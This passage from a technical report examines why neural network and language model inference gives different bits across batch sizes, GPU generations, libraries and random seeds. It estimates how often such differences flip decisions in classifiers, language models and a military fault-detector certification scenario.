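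A user's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the server, but usually not on what they ask. When Cankaya changed the text of the other requests but not their number, the first request's output never changed. Changing the number generally altered the output, although some adjacent batch sizes, such as four and five, occasionally gave the same bits. For prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size did not affect the results while the model was processing the prompt, probably because the software used the same kernels for every batch size.

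Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, can be an exception. *DiFR* notes that some of these models limit how many tokens a subnetwork may accept, so one request's tokens can affect which subnetworks process another's. The other requests then change the calculation itself, so exact arithmetic would not remove the difference.

### A thousand answers to one question

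Horace He and his team measured the effect for Thinking Machines in September 2025. They gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large language model with public weights, and collected 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. Although the model used greedy decoding, it produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The answers diverged further at later points where two tokens had nearly equal scores. With batch-invariant kernels, which keep the reduction order the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

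Thinking Machines used this result to argue that running many threads at once doesn't by itself make a GPU's results vary. The repeated matrix multiplication ran many threads, yet its results never changed. The order in which threads finish matters only if it sets the order of addition, as it does with atomic additions, and a language model normally uses none when it answers a request. Thinking Machines therefore rejects the usual explanation, which it calls "concurrency + floating point", that threads finish in an unpredictable order and rounding turns the changing order into changing results. The batch effect also occurs on ordinary processors and on Google's TPUs, so it isn't specific to GPUs.

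The thousand answers alone cannot settle the dispute, because batch-invariant kernels add in a fixed order and so would also have removed any variation caused by atomic additions. The repeated matrix multiplication is better evidence, but it covers only one operation. Cankaya's 2026 experiments overcome much of this limitation, because they used complete models and unmodified standard software. Threads finished at unpredictable times in those experiments too, but the bits changed only when the batch size or another condition changed, except in some models with compressed weights.

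In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found the same effect on a larger set of questions. When they varied only the load on SGLang, a program for running language models, 33 of 1,319 answers to school mathematics problems changed.

Later work also qualifies the argument. Cankaya's tests with compressed weights show that some kernels in use still contain atomic additions, although a language model does not need them to answer a request. Researchers also disagree about split-K, the usual name for cutting up the sums in a matrix multiplication. According to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025), the order in which split-K combines its pieces depends on thread scheduling, which would make the order vary between runs. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across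 GPU Architectures*, describe an older version that uses atomic additions and their own version, which adds the pieces in a fixed order. A certifier therefore can't tell from the name "split-K" whether a kernel is repeatable, and someone has to examine the code.

Xin and colleagues point out that results can still vary when every kernel is batch-invariant, if the software switches between kernels according to batch size. The choice of kernel must therefore also be independent of batch size.

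### A computer that handles one input at a time

A weapon's onboard computer doesn't serve many users at once. If a fault detector processes one set of sensor readings at a time, its batch size is always one. This removes the first two steps in the chain, and with them the cause of the 80 different answers.

The problem could return in the test laboratory. To save hours, an independent team might process 10,000 recorded cases 32 at a time, and the kernels could then add numbers in a different order than they do on board. The team would have to run the cases one at a time, as the weapon does, or show that the kernels are batch-invariant.

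A single input to the system may also become a batch inside the network. For example, a program might find several objects in a camera image, cut them out and classify them together. The number of objects then sets the batch size, so the score for one vehicle could depend slightly on how many other objects are in view. The program could keep the batch size constant by filling empty places with blank cut-outs. *CoRun* (2026) builds on this idea for language models, since common kernels keep the same reduction order when the batch shape is fixed. However, NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* warns that the same input can give different outputs in different positions within a batch, so the team would also have to check the effect of position.

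A language model has a further source of variation, even with a single user. To save time, the software often stores intermediate results for text it has already processed. Thinking Machines describes a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles stored and new text separately. If 80 of 128 tokens are already stored, the kernel needs five blocks, three for the stored tokens and two for the other 48. If nothing is stored, it needs four. This changes how the sums are grouped, so the answer could depend on what the computer processed earlier. Clearing the stored results before each request would prevent this.

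The results of atomic additions can vary at any batch size. The team would have to check for these additions in every kernel the network uses, including kernels that unpack compressed weights. Compressed weights are attractive on a small computer because they take up less memory.

The choice of kernel can also vary if a program times the kernels and picks the fastest. When two are almost equally fast, a small disturbance can change which one measures as faster. Cooper and colleagues ran the same search twice on the same GPU for nine sizes of matrix multiplication, and the second search picked a different configuration for one of them. PyTorch has an optional feature that runs such a search for convolutions, the main operation in many image networks, each time the program starts. With it switched on, a computer could give different bits after a restart.

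TensorRT, NVIDIA's tool for preparing trained networks to run on a particular GPU, times the candidate kernels in advance and saves the ones it chooses in a file called an engine. NVIDIA states that a finished engine gives the same output for the same input in the same environment, unless it has a layer that generates random numbers or one that writes two values to the same position. A developer who avoids both cases can freeze the engine file along with the weights, and a hash of that file then covers the choice of kernels.

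Freezing the engine doesn't help an independent team rebuild it, which the Air Force's manual recommends. NVIDIA's *Precision Control* states that building the same network twice typically won't produce engines with bit-identical results, because the timings differ slightly each time. The developer can record which kernel the first build used for each layer and make later builds use the same ones. The independent team would need that record along with the source code and the weights.

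## What changes when the chip, the library or the compiler changes?

Freezing the engine file fixes which kernels run on one kind of GPU. If a developer moves the network to another chip, or updates a library or compiler, the configuration c in y = F(p, x, c, r) changes, and the output bits can change too.

### Why the same sum differs between chips

Most modern processors have a fused multiply-add instruction, which computes a × b + c and rounds once, at the end. Separate instructions round twice, after the multiplication and after the addition. In three-digit decimal arithmetic, separate instructions computing 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 round the product from 1.5129 to 1.51 and return 0. The fused instruction keeps the whole product and returns 0.0029. Cooper and colleagues point out that the fused instruction returns the same bits on every NVIDIA architecture. However, the compiler often decides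 which operations to fuse, so a new compiler can change a result even when the source code stays the same.

The number of processors on a chip affects how a library splits sums. For the multiplication with 64 tiles, splitting each sum in two made better use of an H100. A chip with 64 processors would gain nothing from the split, so a library might leave the sums whole on that chip and get different last digits.

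The matrix circuits also differ. NVIDIA's GPUs do most of a network's multiplications on Tensor Cores, units that multiply small blocks of two matrices and add the products to a running total in one instruction. The IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic fixes the result of a single addition or multiplication, but not how a Tensor Core adds many products at once. NVIDIA does not publish how many digits the circuits keep in intermediate results or how they round.

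### Working out the hidden arithmetic

In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) inferred these details by giving Tensor Cores sums with known answers. To find out how many digits the circuits keep, they added 1, −1 and a third number, which they halved repeatedly until it vanished from the result. On NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, it vanished once it was smaller than 2^−24.

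To find the order of addition, they filled each possible subset of the sixteen products and the running total with large numbers that cancelled, then compared the chip's result with the one it returned when the subset held only zeros. If the two matched, the circuit must add up that subset by itself before adding anything else.

An Ampere chip adds the running total and the first eight products, then adds the other eight to the result. Hopper, the H100's generation, adds all sixteen products and the running total in one step. In each step, the circuit lines up every number with the largest one and cuts off the digits that don't fit instead of rounding. Ampere keeps 24 bits and Hopper keeps 25. A third generation, Ada Lovelace, has the same structure as Ampere.

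These differences can change an answer completely. Suppose that two of the first eight products are 1,000,000 and −1,000,000, one of the last eight is 1/1,024, and the rest are zero. Under the rules that Badash and colleagues recovered, an Ampere chip cancels the two large numbers, then adds the small one and returns 1/1,024, which is exact. A Hopper chip aligns all three numbers at once, and 1/1,024 is too small next to a million to fall within the digits the chip keeps, so it returns 0. Real sums seldom cancel so neatly, and any difference is usually in the last digits.

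Badash and colleagues wrote the rules into a simulator that runs on an ordinary processor. They tested it on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 by 16 matrices, and every output matched the GPU's bit for bit. The simulator covers the Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace generations and several 16-bit and 8-bit number formats.

The exact match has been shown only for small custom kernels that call the Tensor Cores directly. Attention, convolutions and whole networks were left for later work. The simulator is also slow, taking 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro. That may not matter for a small fault detector, because a 128 by 128 multiplication needs about 33,000 times fewer operations and should take a few milliseconds at the same rate.

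A library also divides large multiplications into Tensor Core instructions. Yang and colleagues reconstructed how cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source matrix library, does this. Their own kernels matched its output bit for bit on the H100 and on two newer chips, the GB200 and GB300, except where they had found a bug in cuBLAS. These kernels run on the same Tensor Cores as cuBLAS, so the team didn't need to simulate the circuits. An analyst could combine both studies to predict cuBLAS results without a GPU, but only for Hopper, the H100's generation, because it is the only one that both cover.

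### Measured differences between chips

Cooper and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on an A100, an L40S (an Ada Lovelace chip) and an H100, with identical software and identical input bits. They multiplied matrices of seven shapes and sizes in single precision using cuBLAS. None of the seven gave the same bits on all three chips:

| Chips compared | Cases that differed |
|---|---|
| A100 and L40S | 7 of 7 |
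| H100 and L40S | 5 of 7 |
| A100 and H100 | 4 of 7 |

When two chips gave different outputs, 88 to 99 per cent of the numbers in the output differed, though by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale. Cooper and colleagues attribute the matching cases to cuBLAS happening to select the same kernel on both chips. When they used their own kernels, which fix the order of addition and avoid Tensor Cores, all seven cases matched on all three chips.

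In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) tested complete language models for a company that sells verifiable AI services. Two H100 machines answered 1,000 prompts, and all of the outputs matched over 10,000 runs. No outputs matched between an A100 and an H100. However, the researchers compared hashes that covered the logits as well as the tokens. The logits differed by only about one part in ten million, which is enough to change a hash, so many of the answers may still have had the same text.

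Alves and colleagues attribute the differences between architectures mainly to software scheduling, not to the arithmetic circuits. The single-precision experiment shows that changing the kernel alone can change the bits. Hawkeye's results show that matching the kernels would not always make the bits identical, since the same Tensor Core operation can round differently on another GPU generation.

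Some apparent hardware differences are caused by differences in the input. One of the models Cooper and colleagues tested, Llama 3.2, normally uses a template that inserts the current date into every prompt. When a test ran past midnight, the GPUs received different prompts, and up to 37.6 per cent of answers appeared to depend on the chip. Fixing the date removed the effect. A certifier comparing two chips would have to check that clocks, file names and other incidental inputs match.

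### What the vendors promise

Vendors do promise bit-identical results, but only under conditions, which vary from one library to another.

| Library | What must stay the same | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| cuBLAS 13.3 | Toolkit version, chip architecture, number of processors | Several streams at once, fixed-point emulation, optional atomic additions |
| cuDNN 9.10.2 | Library version, chip architecture | Certain training routines |
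| Intel oneMKL, ordinary processor | Executable, number of threads, instruction path | One of the supported threading systems |
| Intel oneMKL, Intel GPU | Product name of the GPU | Everything except matrix-by-matrix routines |
| PyTorch | Release, platform, device | Operations with no deterministic version |

The conditions for cuBLAS come from NVIDIA's *CUBLAS Library*. The number of processors is easy to overlook because NVIDIA has sold versions of the same chip with different numbers enabled. A developer could also miss the exception for streams, which are queues of work for the GPU. When several streams are active, cuBLAS may select a different implementation to improve overall speed. If a weapon's computer ran a fault detector in one stream and another network in a second, the detector's score could depend on what the other network was doing. NVIDIA suggests several remedies, such as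 reserving separate working memory for each stream.

NVIDIA states that no routine in cuDNN, its library of neural network routines, guarantees the same bits across GPU architectures. It also warns, in the documentation for a related matrix library, that changing the spacing of a matrix in memory may change the result.

Ordinary processors have the same problem in a milder form. Intel's mathematics library, oneMKL, checks which processor it is running on and follows the code path written for that processor's instructions. One path might add eight single-precision numbers at a time and another sixteen, which groups the sum differently. Intel's *Obtaining Numerically Reproducible Results* (2025) describes a mode that lets a developer fix the path. The mode typically reduces speed by 10 to 20 per cent, and restricting a new processor to an old path can reduce it by more than half.

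Intel's *Reproducibility Conditions* (2025) describes a stricter mode that keeps results bit-identical when the number of threads changes, but only for a few matrix routines on two families of instructions. The conditions also allow for running a program on different processors if the developer fixes the number of threads. This makes them more useful for re-hosting than NVIDIA's, which apply only within one chip architecture.

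Intel's *Primitive Attributes* describes a deterministic mode in its neural network library, oneDNN, to support "debugging, validation and certification". The guarantee applies only to repeated runs on one platform, so it would help a team repeat its own tests but not transfer the results to another chip.

PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) gives the weakest guarantee. Results may differ between releases, individual code revisions and platforms, and between the CPU and GPU in the same computer. PyTorch also selects one of several implementations of attention while the program runs. Each gives repeatable results when running a trained network, but they add numbers in different orders, so the output bits depend on which one PyTorch selects. A developer can restrict PyTorch to one implementation.

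### When rebuilding changes the network

Rebuilding a TensorRT engine can change its bits even on the same chip, because TensorRT chooses kernels by timing them, and the timings vary. NVIDIA warns that running other work on the GPU during the build can also lead TensorRT to choose poor kernels.

An editable timing cache is a file that records the first build's choices so that later builds can repeat them. NVIDIA tells developers to turn it on for the first build and to keep the logs. However, NVIDIA's *Optimizing Builder Performance* explains that if a layer is missing from the cache, TensorRT times the candidates again and adds the result. An independent team that rebuilds the engine would therefore have to confirm that nothing was missing. NVIDIA's *Algorithm Selection and Reproducible Builds* notes that the editable cache replaced an earlier mechanism, so a build procedure from an old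 certification might not work with a newer version of TensorRT.

Other software does the same kind of timed search, called autotuning, and some programs run it on the machine where the network will operate. Cooper and colleagues ran one search over the same candidates on their three GPUs, and it selected the same configuration on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. An autotuner measures speed and doesn't check whether candidates produce bit-identical results. Yang and colleagues built a checker that compares compiled kernels and can limit the search to candidates that do.

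Just-in-time compilers build code during operation instead of beforehand. PyTorch's *Engine Caching* describes a version of TensorRT, called TensorRT-RTX, that compiles kernels when the network runs and caches them for later runs. Filling the cache in advance would reduce the variation, but the software could still compile new kernels if the cache were lost. The Air Force's guidance against just-in-time compilation aims to prevent this.

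Graphics drivers can also compile code. Developers sometimes ship a kernel in an intermediate form, which the driver turns into machine code when the program loads. Yang and colleagues warn that a driver update can then change the output bits. This is a good reason to treat such an update as a change of tool chain, though the Air Force's manual is unclear on whether it counts as one. Developers can avoid the problem by shipping machine code compiled for the exact chip.

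Freezing this software also preserves its faults. NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.1 Update 2* contains critical fixes for cuBLAS errors that could produce incorrect results in certain configurations, and *cuBLAS Patches* lists a later fix for wrong results on two newer chips. A program office with an affected version would have to choose between keeping a known fault and changing a certified configuration. NVIDIA identifies the affected algorithms by number, so an office that had recorded which algorithms its network uses could check whether the fault affects it.

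### Faulty hardware

Everything so far assumes that the chip works as designed. Deterministic software does not stop a defective circuit from sometimes returning a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. It also does not stop radiation from flipping a stored bit in a healthy chip.

Such errors can be far larger than rounding differences. In bfloat16, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it to about 0.504. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10^38, which would probably make every other term in the sum negligible.

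Alves and colleagues met this problem in their tests, when faulty memory made outputs vary. They switched on error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can detect and repair small errors. The Air Force already requires this kind of protection for volatile memory, but the protection does not cover mistakes in the arithmetic circuits.

Determinism makes faults easier to find. If correct runs always give the same bits, any mismatch between two runs is evidence of a fault. In a network whose output normally varies, a small error could be mistaken for a rounding difference. A permanent defect might produce the same wrong answer every time, so the comparison should include a second chip of the same model.

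### When the chip goes out of production

Suppose the Air Force has certified a neural network that detects faults on board a weapon and can issue a Safing Command. The network runs on an embedded Ampere-generation GPU, and the program office has frozen the weights, the engine file, the libraries and the driver. Years later, the manufacturer stops making the chip.

The office could buy spares. If they have the same architecture and number of processors, the configuration stays the same and the re-hosting rule does not apply. This works until the spares run out.

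A new generation of chip would make the old engine useless, because NVIDIA ties each engine to one version of TensorRT and one compute capability, a number that identifies the GPU's set of features. The developers would have to build a new engine, with newer libraries and a newer driver if the old ones did not support the chip. The weights file would still match its certified hash, but the new engine would not. The old timing cache would be little help, since its measurements came from a different chip.

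The software would have a new processor and probably a new tool chain. Either change calls for another NSCCA under the Air Force's rule, even though the source code and weights are unchanged. The rule is only a recommendation ("should"), but the office may field only certified configurations, so it would need approval for the new one anyway.

For a conventional program, the team could rerun the old tests on the new chip and investigate every output that differed. For the network, the last digits of almost every score might differ, so a difference would no longer indicate a fault. The team would have to decide how large a difference to accept, then look closely at the cases near the threshold.

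That allowance is a problem for an analysis that also looks for sabotage, because, as Badash and colleagues warn, a malicious operator could hide harmful changes among differences that people attribute to the hardware. A simulator like theirs would let the team recreate the old chip's matrix multiplications and see which differences the new arithmetic explains, even after the last old chip had failed. The simulator would also have to cover the network's other operations.

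While the computers were being replaced, some weapons would have the old chip and some the new. If an old and a new computer received identical readings close to the threshold, one weapon might make itself safe while the other did not. The office would have to maintain two certified configurations until the last old computer was replaced.

If the developers had used arithmetic that gives the same bits on both chips, a new NSCCA would still be required, but the team could test whether the two chips' outputs match exactly. The developers would need to choose such arithmetic before the first certification, because switching to it later would change the bits.

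## How often do numerical differences or random sampling change a decision?

While old and new chips are both in service, two computers can disagree only about readings that score close to the threshold. How often they disagree therefore depends on how much their scores differ and how many readings score near the threshold.

### Inputs close to the threshold

Suppose that two runs of a network with a single output never differ by more than d. If an input scores further than d from the threshold, both runs put it on the same side. Only inputs within d of the threshold, above or below, can get different decisions, so the share at risk is about

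2d × f

where f is the density of scores at the threshold, meaning the share of inputs per unit of score. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the density would be 1 everywhere. A good fault detector gives most inputs a score near 0 or 1, so its density in the middle is lower. For d = 0.001 and f = 0.5, the share at risk is

2 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.001

or 0.1 per cent. A detector that scores ten inputs a second handles 864,000 a day, so 864 of them would be at risk.

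Fewer than 864 decisions would change, because a deviation changes a decision only if it is towards the threshold and large enough to cross it. If every deviation were exactly 0.001 and equally likely to go up or down, about 432 decisions would change. Smaller deviations would change proportionally fewer, but only a deviation of zero guarantees that no decision changes for any set of inputs.

When a network chooses among several options, how easily its decision can change depends on the margin, the gap between the best and second-best scores. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, prove that a decision cannot change if its margin is more than twice the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the probabilities. In the toy vocabulary above, "all" leads "the" by 0.44 to 0.33, so the choice is safe as long as the total variation stays below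 0.055.

### Why the average can mislead

The figure of 0.1 per cent is an average over all inputs, and the risk may be much higher for the inputs that matter most. In a network that detects missile launches, for example, almost all the data show nothing unusual and score near 0. Ambiguous data, such as those from a space launch that resembles an attack, might score between 0.45 and 0.55. If those scores are spread evenly, their density is 10, and the same deviation of 0.001 could change the decision for 2 per cent of them, twenty times the average.

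In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) measured this kind of clustering in image classifiers. Before converting the ResNet-50 network to 8-bit integers, Rane selected the 200 training images with the smallest margins. One conversion changed the decision on 51 of them, but on only 10 of 200 images chosen at random.

An independent team could select test cases in the same way. Rane produced 40 converted image classifiers that changed at least 0.5 per cent of decisions on a much larger set of images. The 200 low-margin images revealed changes in all 40, and the random images revealed them in 38.

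At-risk inputs also tend to cluster in time. Readings taken a tenth of a second apart are similar, so a sensor that hovers at the threshold for a minute produces 600 at-risk inputs in a row. A detector that averages 864 a day might receive none for weeks and then thousands during one developing fault.

A wide margin does not protect a decision if the software changes the input. When a program batches texts of different lengths, it usually pads the shorter ones with blank tokens. Some of the classifiers that Kasa and colleagues tested had learned a separate adjustment for each position in the text, and padding on the left moved every real word to a new position. Changing the padded length changed about one in five of these classifiers' labels, including some confident ones. Exact arithmetic would not have prevented this, because the inputs were different. A team that padded its test cases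 differently from the fielded system would have the same problem.

### Measured rates in classifiers

The table's first and last rows come from Kasa and colleagues, who trained 180 text classifiers and kept the 158 that clearly beat guessing. The other rows come from Rane, who converted four image classifiers and one sentence-sentiment classifier, then compared every decision with the original network's.

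| What changed | Share of decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Batch shape, in single precision | 0 of 226,104 |
| Software that runs the network, in single precision | 0 in each of 34 conversions |
| NVIDIA's default TF32 setting, which shortens numbers before multiplying | Up to 0.11% |
| Conversion to FP16, a 16-bit format with 11 significant bits | Up to 0.33% |
| Conversion to 8-bit integers, where accuracy stayed within one point | 2.4% to 4.1% (images), 0.3% to 2.1% (sentences) |
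| Move from a GPU in single precision to an ordinary processor in 8-bit integers | 0.3% to 5.6%, depending on the type of classifier |

In single precision, rounding differences almost never changed a classification. But as with the warhead limits, trials without an event only put an upper limit on its rate. For 226,104 comparisons without a change, the 95 per cent limit is about one in 75,000, which at ten inputs a second would still allow 11 changes a day. The true limit is higher, since many comparisons used the same texts and classifiers.

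Bfloat16 causes much larger changes in probability. In experiments by Kasa and colleagues, changing only the batch shape moved one prediction's probability by 56.7 percentage points. Most labels stayed the same because most margins were wide, but a system that also uses the probability, for example to decide whether to alert a person, could still behave differently.

Many of these changes don't show up in accuracy figures. One 8-bit version of ResNet-50 was only 0.15 percentage points less accurate than the original on 7,854 images, yet it changed about 320 decisions. It corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones. The other changes replaced one wrong answer with another.

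Converting to 8-bit integers changes the stored weights, so a certifier would analyse the result as a new artifact. The conversion software sets the scale of the integers using a sample of calibration images. Two builds of ResNet-50 calibrated on different samples disagreed on 3.4 per cent of decisions, so an independent team would need the developer's exact sample to reproduce the conversion.

The same 8-bit file may give different results on different chips. *Is INT8 Portable?* (2026) compared devices running the same file on 1,000 images. Devices with the same integer kernel agreed on every image, while devices with different kernels disagreed on 35 to 42. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026), two ARM processors produced identical bytes for 500 images with each of two networks.

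### How one token changes the rest of an answer

A flipped decision in a classifier affects only one input. In a language model, each token becomes input to the next step, so after one flip two runs continue from different texts, and even perfect arithmetic from then on would not remove the difference.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an example. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another, it gave "know" 46.64 per cent and "have" 46.65 per cent. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different word in each run, and the answers diverged from there.

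The team tested four models with seven or eight billion weights. Two were reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The researchers ran each model in 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated the tests in three number formats on mathematics and programming problems, always with greedy decoding. The results for one of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, show how much the format matters:

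| Measurement across the 12 configurations | bfloat16 | FP16 | Single precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of accuracy, AIME'24 (30 problems) | 9.15 points | 5.74 points | 0 |
| Standard deviation of accuracy, MATH500 (500 problems) | 1.04 points | 1.12 points | 0.12 points |
| Average standard deviation of answer length, AIME'24 | 9,190 tokens | 5,990 tokens | 0 |
| Problems with diverging answers, MATH500 | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% |
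| Average position of the first difference, MATH500 | Token 65 | Token 395 | Token 1,826 |

Yuan and colleagues summarise the top row as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which understates the spread. With 12 configurations, a standard deviation of 9.15 points means the best and worst were at least 17 points apart. But AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a single answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On the larger MATH500, accuracy varied by only about one point, although nearly every answer differed somewhere. Many of these differences were in wording or working and did not change the final result.

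The other two models, which answer without long reasoning, varied less. Their accuracy on AIME'24 had a standard deviation below two points in bfloat16, and the length of their answers varied by hundreds of tokens instead of thousands.

Studies disagree about how batch size affects variation in token probabilities. Yuan and colleagues found less variation in larger batches, for sizes from 8 to 32. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for sizes from 2 to 16, on three NVIDIA GPUs and a Huawei chip. A developer therefore can't rely on a particular batch size to keep the variation small.

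### The same calculation for language models

Cooper and colleagues applied the threshold calculation to language models by measuring margins at 2.6 million token positions. A margin of 0.1 nats means that the best token is about 10 per cent more probable than the next. Most margins were large, but about 1 per cent were below 0.1 nats and about one in 10,000 was below 0.001. For small x, the share of margins below x was roughly proportional to x. Increasing precision tenfold therefore reduces flips about tenfold, but no increase eliminates them.

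In bfloat16, moving to another GPU typically shifted the margin by about 0.063 nats. If the share of margins below x is 0.1x, within the range the team measured, 0.63 per cent of positions have a margin smaller than this shift. Only half the shifts point in the direction that changes the choice, so the chance p of a flip is about 0.3 per cent per token. The chance of at least one flip in an answer of L tokens is

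1 − (1 − p)^L

which comes to about 47 per cent for 200 tokens and 96 per cent for 1,000.

The measurements follow the same pattern. Cooper and colleagues compared greedy answers from an A100, an L40S and an H100 for three models on four sets of problems. In bfloat16, 31 to 100 per cent of problems got different answer text on at least one pair of chips. With LayerCast, Yuan and colleagues' method of calculating in single precision, the figure never exceeded 0.51 per cent. The typical shift between the A100 and L40S with LayerCast was 0.000018 nats, which by the same formula gives about a 0.09 per cent chance of a flip in 1,000 tokens.

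The formula also suggests having a language model answer in one token if it only has to report "fault" or "no fault", because a thousand tokens of reasoning beforehand would add a thousand chances for a flip. The developer would have to weigh the lower risk against any accuracy lost by leaving out the reasoning.

### Temperature and seeds

All these comparisons used the highest-scoring option. Language models often draw tokens at random instead, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely tokens. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying the softmax function. In the toy vocabulary, the probability of "all" is 0.44 at a temperature of 1, 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.35 at a temperature of 2. Programs can't divide by zero, so they treat a temperature of zero as an instruction to decode greedily.

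The random numbers normally come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that turns a seed into a sequence that looks random but is always the same for the same seed. To draw a token, a program can lay the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and pick the token whose interval contains the next random number. "All" covers the interval from 0 to about 0.4432, and "the" comes next.

A fixed seed makes this draw repeatable only if the scores are bit-exact too. Suppose the generator produces 0.4432. The program picks "the" if the boundary lies at 0.44319, but "all" if rounding moves the boundary to 0.44321. Rounding can change a greedy choice only when the top two tokens nearly tie, but it can change a seeded draw whenever the random number falls next to a boundary, even if one token is much more likely than the others.

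Fu and colleagues ran the same prompts 50 times alongside other requests that varied, and found that token probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. This pattern follows from the softmax function. With two tokens, a small change in the difference between their logits changes a token's probability p by p(1 − p) times that amount. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

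*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that repeatable sampling requires separate fixes for the random draw and the arithmetic. Seeding the random number generator makes the draw repeatable, while deterministic kernels and batch-invariant serving make the model's scores repeatable.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a system that addresses both numerical differences and random sampling. PyTorch's usual sampling function is not repeatable when the batch changes, so the developers replaced it with one that adds seeded noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. This gives the same probabilities as an ordinary draw. In one test of 50 trials, the standard software produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced one.

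Replaying a sampled answer requires recording more than the seed. Alves and colleagues include the software container, GPU architecture, driver version and decoding settings in each request.

AlphaFold 3, which predicts how a protein and a smaller molecule fit together, also uses seeds. It generates five candidate structures from random numbers and ranks them. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (Pazienza, 2026) made 300 predictions on two generations of Google's TPU with the same seeds. The top-ranked candidate differed between the generations in 18 per cent of cases.

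Most of these changes had little practical effect because the competing structures were very similar. The top prediction switched between correct and incorrect in 3.3 to 3.7 per cent of cases across the platforms Pazienza compared, and in about 10 per cent when the seed changed. However, a user can see and record the seed, while AlphaFold 3 displays no warning that its result depends on the chip.

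### Language models in a simulated crisis

Random sampling can change the substance of military advice. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) gave five models a fictional confrontation between the United States and China over Taiwan and asked each to recommend, in its own words, a course of action to the American president. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which newer generations have since overtaken.

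The researchers collected 20 responses to the same prompt at a temperature of 1, which was then the default, and compared all 190 pairs. They repeated this 20 times for each model. A separate language model scored how far each pair differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. In a check on other texts, replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17 and changing the meaning gave 0.37. The researchers treated scores of 0.25 or more as a sign of some real difference in meaning.

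All five models exceeded that level. One pair of GPT-4 responses scored 0.73. Both recommended talks through the United Nations, but one advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now. The other advised spending $200 million on automated defences and allowing crews to use flares and sound cannons against the other side's maritime militia. Lowering the temperature reduced the differences, but even at 0.2 the four OpenAI models varied more than texts with the same meaning should.

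The responses became more alike when the researchers added a specific incident in which an American ship misfired and caused casualties. The researchers suggest that a narrower question leaves fewer reasonable answers. The study measured how much the recommendations differed, not whether they were sound, and it used only one basic scenario for these tests, so it can't show how often random sampling would turn good advice into bad.

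### Rewording the question

Shrivastava and colleagues also set the temperature to zero and changed the prompt. They wrote two alternatives with the same meaning for each point in the briefing and combined them at random into 20 versions. For three of the four OpenAI models, the answers varied about as much as they had when the researchers repeated one prompt at a temperature of 0.2. GPT-4's answers varied less.

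Larger changes had larger effects. When the researchers changed the crisis, the model's role or the country it advised, most models' advice varied about as much as it had at temperatures of 0.6 to 0.8. This comparison is harder to interpret because different crises might reasonably warrant different advice.

Numerical variation may also have affected the rewording results. The models ran on OpenAI's servers, and the researchers collected one response per wording, so they could not tell how much the answers would have varied without rewording. Repeating each prompt on a bit-exact system would separate the two effects.

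A deterministic mode cannot remove the effect of rewording, because rewording changes the input x in y = F(p, x, c, r), and determinism controls only c and r. Two officers who describe the same situation in different words could receive different recommendations, even though each would get the same answer every time they repeated their own wording.

Repeatability can make the problem harder to notice. With random sampling, an officer who asks the same question five times may get conflicting answers, which is a sign that more than one answer is fairly probable. A deterministic system gives the same answer all five times, even if another answer was almost as probable. The officer would have to reword the question or see the probabilities to find out how easily the answer could have changed.

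Sensor networks face an equivalent problem because two measurements of the same condition are never exactly alike. In the textbook unit that scored 0.70474, raising the third reading from 0.100 to 0.101 raises the score by about 0.00019, which is roughly 3,000 times the spacing between neighbouring single-precision numbers near that score. In such a detector, ordinary sensor noise could change far more decisions than rounding does, and the independent team would have to test the effect of noise separately.

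## Can inference on GPUs be made bit-exact, and at what cost?

Fixing how a network does its arithmetic can remove numerical differences in its outputs, but not differences caused by sensor noise or reworded prompts. On a single type of GPU, developers have made complete language models return the same bits at any batch size, though this often increases running time by a quarter to a half. Identical bits across GPU generations are harder to achieve, and the best-tested method guarantees them only for a network's matrix multiplications.

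### Deterministic settings

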